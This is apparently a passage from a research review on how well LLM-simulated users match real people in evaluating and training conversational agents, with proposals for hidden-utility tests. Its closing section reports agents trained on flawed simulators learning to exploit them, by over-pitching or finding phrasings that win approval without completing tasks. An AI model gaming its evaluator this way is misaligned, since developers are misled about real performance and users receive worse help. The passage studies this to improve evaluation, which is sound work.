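Asking the model to act more human had mixed results. On 50 tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

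### Errors that cancel in the average

Seshadri and colleagues ran retail tasks from τ-bench five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from none to five, so the simulated success rate across them is 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the simulator looks nearly right on average.

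The average hides larger errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues measure these with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated users|

The sum runs over the six difficulty levels, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. For American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with people was 39.0%. If all levels have equal weight, these two levels account for 8.6 of the 15.1 points.

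Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical artefact, because a task may fail five times in a row by chance. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with five failures would still succeed about 14% of the time when run again, which is almost half of the 30.8%. The same reasoning lowers the 60% level only to 57%, so chance in sorting the tasks into levels doesn't explain the overestimate there. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could explain it.

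The same caution applies to an experiment in which the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four if rerun with the same prompt.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* sorts tasks by their average result across all the simulators and reports a calibration error of 8.1 points between groups of people. The simulators' errors ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure but ranked 28th of 31 on the overall index, so a simulator can produce roughly the right success rates without behaving much like people. This is mildly encouraging for hidden-utility tests, which score only the outcome. But the people talked to just one agent, and a simulator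 that gets the success rate right for that agent could get it wrong for another.

The errors also fell unevenly on different groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English (SAE) with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
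| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The simulated 50% describes the first group well but is more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the two. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

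Adding demographic details to the prompt did not reliably reduce the simulator's calibration error. When the prompt gave the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

In the school study, GPT-4.1 writes every stakeholder's messages, so the 65.1% success rate reflects very little of the variety in how people express themselves. A hidden utility function would make dialect easy to study, because speakers of different dialects could receive the same preferences, as the vague and precise stakeholders did.

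Seshadri and colleagues also assigned blame for 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Role-playing may account for some of the human mistakes. In one task, a customer with too little credit has to ask about splitting a payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and finally about cancelling the order. A real customer would know what they wanted, but a participant has to remember someone else's fallback plans.

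### A more favourable verdict from tutoring and writing

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for simulated users. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people either worked through a maths problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI assistant. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in conversations with the same nine assistants, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated them.

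Without further guidance, the simulated maths students wrote 89.5 words per message, compared with 15.5 for people. The researchers therefore added user profiles. For maths, the most useful profiles described only how the person interacts, including message length, how often they ask for clarification and how they respond to feedback. These profiles brought the average down to 23.5 words. For writing, full profiles that also covered the person's document preferences and writing habits worked best.

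The table shows how closely ratings from simulated conversations matched people's ratings, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Each of the 27 groups pairs an assistant with a difficulty level or a document type.

| What is compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
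| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the middle row that simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation, at less than 3% of the cost. The improvement is real but depends on the row. For ranking the nine tutors, the simulator without profiles did slightly better. In writing, seven of the nine assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so people barely distinguished them either, and we can't conclude much from the low correlations in the bottom row.

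Dou and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion mainly because they used correlation, which tests how well simulated users rank assistants but ignores errors that raise every assistant's score equally. The two τ-bench studies measured success rates with a single agent, so they could detect inflated scores but couldn't test a ranking. Both sets of results can therefore be correct. The tutors that Dou and colleagues compared were also fairly easy to rank, with average human ratings from 5.61 to 8.41.

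The simulator also had an advantage that few testers could give it, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to match. The profiles included the user's confidence and emotional expression, which depend partly on how good the assistant was. A profile of someone who lost patience with a bad tutor could therefore carry some information about the tutor's quality into the simulation, which is the kind of look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. *PRISM-X* (2026) bases its simulated users on a safer source, the demographic details and descriptions that participants wrote themselves.

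The correlation for single conversations is low, but people don't agree much at that level either. In 34 pairs, both people chose the same maths problem and received the same tutor. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of the pairs, and in 35.3% only one person reached the correct answer. No simulator could predict these differences from the problem and the tutor alone.

The interaction profile is the most useful part for hidden-utility tests, because a designer could take message length and other habits from real people without changing the utility function. The profiles describe actual individuals, which may be why they worked better than the general instructions in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. But Dou and colleagues found that simulators followed the interaction attributes less well as profiles became more detailed, and a school stakeholder's prompt already contains a role, a utility table and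 a list of banned words. A habit such as asking few questions could also affect what the stakeholder accepts, as the activity trait did in the film simulators.

### Shoppers with a deliberately bad assistant

A simulator that behaves like people do with familiar agents may still react wrongly to a new one, and most tests involve new agents. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes. Without telling the participants, the researchers sent a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. Participants later reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad recommender and 0.06 with the good one, while average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad one and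 0.38 with the good one.

The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, the second was also given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was trained on the human conversations. For the crucial test, the researchers gave the second and third simulators data only from people who had used the good recommender, then paired both simulators with the bad one. Both showed more frustration, requested more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had.

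Although its prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed, the simulator with only a prompt stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to a summary by Meshi and Goldman (2026), also titled *ConvApparel*. GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem in the school study, often leaving early although its prompt told it to stay.

This test's measure of frustration is weak. A language model judged the simulated users' feelings from the text. When it judged the human conversations, its scores had a correlation of only 0.17 (Kendall's tau) with the participants' own reports, and it exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders. Human outsiders did no better, at 0.12. The experiment therefore shows that simulators with human data sound frustrated at the right times, but not that they lose patience when people would. The participants may also have been unusually forgiving, since they knew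 they were testing a prototype that might work badly.

A trained classifier distinguished the conversations of all three simulators from human ones with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92%. A wrong reaction to a bad proposal can distort a normalised score because the agent uses that reaction to decide what to try next, whereas odd vocabulary doesn't if the agent still understands the message.

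A hidden utility function would make the test more exact. An agent could deliberately offer one timetable and then another that is worth less to the stakeholder, and the researchers would know how much less. People would presumably object to the second timetable, unlike the Ortega parent.

Training a simulated stakeholder on conversations like these would be riskier. Nobody recorded the shoppers' own preferences as numbers. A model trained on their messages learns both how shoppers talk and when they tend to say yes, and it may follow that tendency instead of its assigned utility function. Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on realism reduces control. Researchers still lack a set of human conversations in which they know what each person wanted.

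### Paying people to want a particular timetable

Economists have a standard way to give people known preferences. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) sets out the theory of induced value, which came from seminars Vernon Smith taught in the 1960s. Participants might trade an abstract commodity with no use to them. The experimenter promises a buyer R(q) dollars for acquiring q units, and the buyer keeps whatever is left after paying for the units. Because the experimenter chose R, the experimenter knows what each unit is worth to the buyer. Smith compares this with owning shares, which people value for the earnings they can claim.

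The same method would work for school timetables. A participant would receive the Ortega parent's background information, utility table and utility-check tool, talk to one of the tested agents, and earn $15 times the normalised score of the timetable they accept. The opening proposal would pay $8.34, the timetable with Ortega at 7:50 would pay $11.71, and the best one would pay $15. Accepting the agent's suggestion to move Ortega to 8:40 would cost the participant 84 cents.

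Nobody has run this test on the school stakeholders. The closest precedent is Lin and colleagues' city-planning game, in which people and language models both played users with hidden weights.

Two parts of the simulated stakeholder's prompt would need a decision, the first being the instruction to be vague or precise. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which gave people the same customer-service tasks as simulators, offers a sensible rule. Participants should get every goal and constraint that success depends on, but no instructions about demeanour, so that they are "free to phrase, hesitate, and react in their own way." The test should measure, among other things, how vague people naturally are.

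The ban on revealing private numbers would have to stay. A participant who earns more for a better timetable has a strong incentive to paste the whole utility table into the chat, which a real parent wouldn't have. Software could block messages that contain weights, or participants could see words like "strongly prefer" instead of numbers, as in the city game, though their exact preferences would then be less certain.

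The test could then check three parts of the simulator's behaviour, starting with its wording. Researchers could compare whether people and simulators volunteer their limits, how long their messages are and how they react to a worse proposal. Simulators may well be too exact. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated players of the board game Othello were more likely than people to name specific squares when they asked an assistant for help. The assistant was less likely to give people the correct answer when they thought aloud, but more likely to give it to simulated players when they did.

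Search is the order in which someone asks for things and explores what is possible. Suppose paid participants were given the Ortega parent's description and table. If they began by asking for an earlier start, as GPT-4.1 did, this would support the view that the conversation shows a natural process of discovery. If most of them began with the peak load, GPT-4.1 was probably following the character description too closely.

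Stopping is harder to validate because it depends on the size of the payment. Any payment that rises with utility gives participants the same ranking of timetables, but their reason to keep looking depends on how much more they could earn. A participant with the 7:50 timetable could earn at most another $3.29, which is worth about ten minutes to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. At ten times the pay, the same person might continue for much longer. Researchers would need to test several levels of payment, which would show how persistence varies with money but not how long a parent would keep looking for the sake of a child's mornings. Participants may also enjoy the puzzle or get bored with it, and Smith noted at least three qualifications to the theory.

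The cost would be manageable, at most $3,270 in payments if a different person played each of the 109 utility functions with each of two agents. By Kang's formula, 109 people per agent are enough to confirm a lead of about 17 percentage points. If people produce leads similar to those in the simulation, this sample could confirm the tool agent's 34-point lead over the chatbot, but not its 10-point lead over the best code agent.

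Experiments with induced values can't show whether real stakeholders hold such preferences. A participant would care about keeping the peak load under 2,500 students because the experimenter pays for it, and would care just as much if the limit were 1,900 or if the table rewarded the longest possible bus queues. Like the simulated parent, the participant also wouldn't have to work out what they want. Testing whether the utility functions are realistic requires people with something of their own at stake, such as parents whose children's schools are about to change hours, or shoppers spending their own money.

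## Evidence from real purchases and from assistants trained on simulated users

A Chinese matchmaking service sells to parents seeking a spouse for an adult child. Its sales agent, built on a language model, texts these customers, and the company records who pays. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with the real ones in 2,790 of these conversations, 793 of which ended in a verified payment.

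### One conversation, two continuations

Chen gave Claude a real conversation up to a chosen point, along with a profile of the customer that included details such as the child's age, education and occupation, and asked it to write the customer's next message. A labelling model then assigned both Claude's message and the customer's real one to a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The engagement bias is the simulated stage minus the real one. If the labelling model overrates interest after a certain exchange, it overrates both messages, so the error cancels in the subtraction.

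Chen did this at up to three points in each of 374 conversations. The bias averaged +0.09 for customers who later paid and +0.40 for those who didn't.

| Customers | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later paid | 16.0% | 13.6% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Never paid | 25.1% | 13.5% | 21.9% | 40.1% |

The simulated customer asked "How much?" at a point where one real customer had written "Busy". The share of non-buyers at the deciding stage stayed at 4.3%, so the simulation didn't produce false purchases. A DeepSeek model playing the customer showed almost the same biases.

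Chen then told Claude that it could be uninterested, stall or not answer, and shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, but the difference between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator could now act uninterested but still didn't distinguish the customers who should be uninterested from those who shouldn't.

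### Why a perfect simulator would fail too

A simulator that imitated customers perfectly would not show a difference of zero, because the grouping depends on something that happens later. Chen nevertheless treats zero as the sign of a faithful simulator.

Suppose that after some exchange, half of all customers write "busy" (stage 0) and half ask the price (stage 3). Eventually, 10% of the first group and 50% of the second pay. A perfect simulator writes each message half the time, so its average stage is 1.5. The real non-buyers average 1.07, since most of them wrote "busy", and the real buyers average 2.5. The perfect simulator therefore has a measured bias of +0.43 for non-buyers and −1.0 for buyers. This is the look-ahead problem from Tennenholtz and colleagues' analysis, but here it affects the measure of bias instead of the simulator.

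A perfect simulator's bias should be about zero across all customers. Chen's sample was roughly half buyers, but only 28% of the service's customers in the data paid. With the real proportions, the ordinary simulator's bias is about +0.31 and the instructed one's is about +0.02. So the ordinary simulator does overstate customers' interest, but the instruction may have fixed more of the problem than Chen believes.

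The results by stage of the conversation support this reading:

| Point in the conversation | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| 60% | +0.43 | +0.28 | 0.15 |
| 90% | +0.50 | −0.20 | 0.71 |

Early on, the simulator overstates both groups' interest by almost the same amount. The overall bias for buyers is small because these early errors are averaged with a later one in the opposite direction. Chen cut the buyers' conversations off at the payment, so the last point falls shortly before they paid, which the simulator couldn't know. Chen attributes the growing difference between the groups to the simulator's inability to lose interest, but some of it would appear with any simulator that can't know who will buy.

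But an average near zero doesn't show that the instructed simulator resists at the right moments. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested timing on 735 real conversations in which the user gave up after eight turns. They asked models after each turn whether the user would leave. The models picked the exact turn in 4% to 11% of conversations. Leaving at random with a probability of one in eight per turn would match the exact turn in 4.9%.

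The researchers also pushed one model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with users. The model then left too early in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, and still left at exactly the right turn in only 4.4%. The study didn't test people on the same task, so they might not predict the turn much better.

Chen's data have other limits. They come from one service in one country, where parents negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly. No person checked the labels. A second labelling model found a similar difference, but both models could be mislabelling curt messages from busy customers as resistance. Every comparison uses a moment when the real customer replied, so despite the paper's title, the study can't show whether simulated customers fall silent when real ones do.

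The most important limit for hidden-utility tests is that Chen's simulators had no preferences to follow. A real customer knows roughly how much a match is worth to the family and what else the money could buy, but the simulators had to guess this from a profile and the conversation so far.

### Willingness from outside

Chen also objects more generally to earlier comparisons of simulators with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* showed with 451 participants that simulators are too cooperative, but the researchers had told each participant what to want. Someone told to book a flight never really decides not to fly. Chen calls this willingness exogenous because it comes from outside the person. A real customer's willingness is endogenous, which means it comes from their own situation. Nobody else can see it, and it can fade during the conversation.

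This criticism of such comparisons is sound. Paid participants can show how people phrase a request or react to a mistake, but not how many would have given up on the purchase. Paying participants according to a utility table, as in Smith's method, has the same limitation.

It is less clear that the argument counts against hidden utility functions. A goal like "book this flight" fixes the decision in advance, but a utility function only assigns a value to each outcome. If Ann values turning down every flight at 36 and the agent finds nothing she values above 30, she should leave. The school stakeholders can't turn down every option, because their utility functions cover only timetables and their prompt forbids them to settle for less than the best. But Drossman and colleagues could have designed them differently.

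### Leaving as one of the outcomes

Two additions would let the Ortega parent walk away. The first is a value for leaving. If the district adopts its opening proposal when the parent gives up, leaving is worth 0.416. The second is a cost c for each message the parent has to write:

net utility = U(final timetable) − c × number of messages

In the published conversation, the parent sees the timetable with a 7:50 start after two messages and could have accepted it in the third. It accepts the best timetable in the eighth. The right decision depends on the cost:

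| The parent's choice | Messages | Net utility, c = 0.02 | Net utility, c = 0.04 | Net utility, c = 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave without asking | 0 | 0.416 | 0.416 | **0.416** |
| Accept the 7:50 start | 3 | 0.524 | **0.464** | 0.404 |
| Hold out for the best timetable | 8 | **0.588** | 0.428 | 0.268 |

With these additions, the score would reward an agent for not wasting the parent's time. It would also help show whether GPT-4.1's early exits were mistakes. All of them break the prompt's rule in the study, but some would be sensible for a parent with a cost of 0.04.

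The parent can't use this table during the conversation, because it doesn't know what the agent will find. It should write another message only if the chance of an improvement times the size of the improvement exceeds c. After the 7:50 proposal, the best timetable would add 0.164. With c at 0.02, another message is worthwhile if it has more than about a 12% chance of producing that timetable. This probability isn't part of the utility function and depends on how competent the agent has seemed so far, so the designer has to add a rule for estimating it or leave it to the model's judgement.

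Models don't reliably act on such costs just because the prompt states them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models bargaining over supply contracts. Each prompt gave the payoffs and a discount factor (the share of a deal's value that remains after each extra round), and told the model to reject any deal that lost money. The weakest group of models still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

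Stronger models were no better at saving time. Their negotiations lasted 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the weakest group and 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Even when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4, so that a deal in round three left the buyer only 16% of its profit, negotiations took an average of 2.63 rounds. The models did respond to the discount, since negotiations lasted longer without it, but they responded too weakly. Walking away was worth nothing in this experiment, so it doesn't show how models would treat a good alternative to a deal.

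Software can make the decision instead. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated buyer or seller a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance. The software uses these to choose each offer and decide whether to accept or walk away. The wording reflects the simulated negotiator's mood but can't change its decisions. Some cases have no price that both sides could accept, and in those cases the tested agent succeeds by ending the negotiation without a deal.

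Chen suggests a similar remedy, a separate model of willingness that controls how cooperative the simulated customer is. This would make refusals consistent, but the designer would still have to find out how many customers should refuse, and why.

A designer could use the 28% purchase rate to set how much simulated customers value leaving, so that 28% of them buy from the same agent. But many different sets of values would produce that rate, and they could give different results with a new agent. For example, some customers might refuse at any price, while others would have bought if the agent had stopped pressing them.

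The agent's actions can also change willingness. A designer could lower the value of the service by a fixed amount after every repeated sales pitch. This rule would be fair in Tennenholtz and colleagues' sense because it depends only on what has already happened. The amount has to come from data on real customers, but a payment record shows only the final decision. A utility function with a value for leaving can therefore test whether an agent recognises a customer who is better off without the product, but it can't predict sales until someone has measured how willingness forms and fades.

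### Assistants trained on different simulators

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, applying reinforcement learning to scores from many simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a simulator by how much people like an assistant trained with it.

They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulator but the same scoring rules and judges. The four main simulators were all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three played a role from a prompt, and the fourth was trained on messages that real users sent to ChatGPT. The last column shows how the assistants did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist for a good reply.

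| Simulator used in training | How it produces the user's messages | Checklist items met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | A prompted model writes every message | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | A real user's first message, then the prompted model | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | As above, with a random persona such as an impatient user | 57.7% |
| Trained on real messages | A real user's first message, then the trained model | 61.5% |

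Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed almost no preference between them. The assistant trained with the model of real users' messages won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play one. Both 95% intervals lie above 50%.

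This evidence is rare and valuable because people did the judging, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of training a simulator on human data. Participants compared the assistant trained with that simulator only with one trained using basic role-play, which also lacked real opening messages. On WildBench, real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between those two assistants. An assistant trained using role-play with real openings and personas might have done noticeably better with people than 50.6%.

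Larger models also helped only the simulator trained on real messages. Moving that simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the checklist result from 61.5% to 64.8%. Building the role-play simulator on a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the result from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant gain in direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a user.

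A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for simulators trained on real messages. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller assistant, which started at 28.8% on WildBench. It reached 39.8% with a prompted simulator, 40.6% with one trained on real messages, and 41.4% with one that also rated each reply privately before answering. Both main simulators began with real opening messages, which may explain part of the contrast with Suh and colleagues' results. The simulators were also smaller than those in Suh and colleagues' work. The study did not have people judge the assistants.

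*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent advantage. Agents trained with its purpose-built simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The first group also did better with all nine simulators that neither group had encountered in training. This makes it unlikely that these agents had merely adapted to one simulator, but it doesn't show how they would do with people.

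The human study does not answer Chen's objection about willingness either. Suh and colleagues let participants choose a topic they knew so that they would care about the text. But they required at least five turns, so participants could not show dissatisfaction by leaving earlier.

### How training enlarges an error

A flaw in a simulator may hardly affect a test and still do serious damage in training. Suppose a sales agent can ask a helpful question, which works with 50% of real customers, or make a pitch, which works with 45%. The simulator reacts correctly to questions but overstates the success of pitches by 10 points. The agent pitches 10% of the time before training:

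| | Share of pitches | Simulated success | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| After training | 100% | 55.0% | 45.0% |

The simulated success rate is only one point too high for the untrained agent. Training then favours pitches because they score better with the simulator, so the simulator's error, which was rare before training, occurs all the time. The agent's simulated success rises by 4.5 points, while its real success falls by the same amount.

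Chen's data suggest that simulators make this kind of error. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The objection to Chen's main comparison doesn't apply here, because these figures don't separate buyers from non-buyers. The extra buyers in the sample should, if anything, have raised the figures for real customers.

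*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a simulator that varied its wording very little earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one trained with a more varied simulator. Its performance on the tasks then got worse, probably because it had found phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent trained with a simulator that agrees too readily can likewise learn to win approval without completing the task.

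Training a simulator on human messages reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As the assistant changes, its conversations become less like those the simulator learned from, and the simulator's replies may become less realistic. Suh and colleagues propose starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and running them for only a few turns. But an assistant trained on short stretches may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes much later.

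A hidden utility function would block one shortcut, because an agent can't raise the Ortega parent's utility by making it sound pleased. But an agent trained on these stakeholders could still learn other shortcuts, such as asking the questions that make GPT-4.1 reveal its private limits, or trying each school's efficient timetables in turn without understanding any of the stakeholders.

Suh and colleagues used a simple check that would expose the first of these habits, if not the second. They tested each assistant with both simulated users. With the basic role-play simulator as the user, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the model of real messages scored 88.7. With the model of real messages as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively, so the first assistant's weakness showed only when the user changed. A developer who had trained an agent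 on parents played by GPT-4.1 could give the same utility functions to a different model and see how much of the improvement remains.
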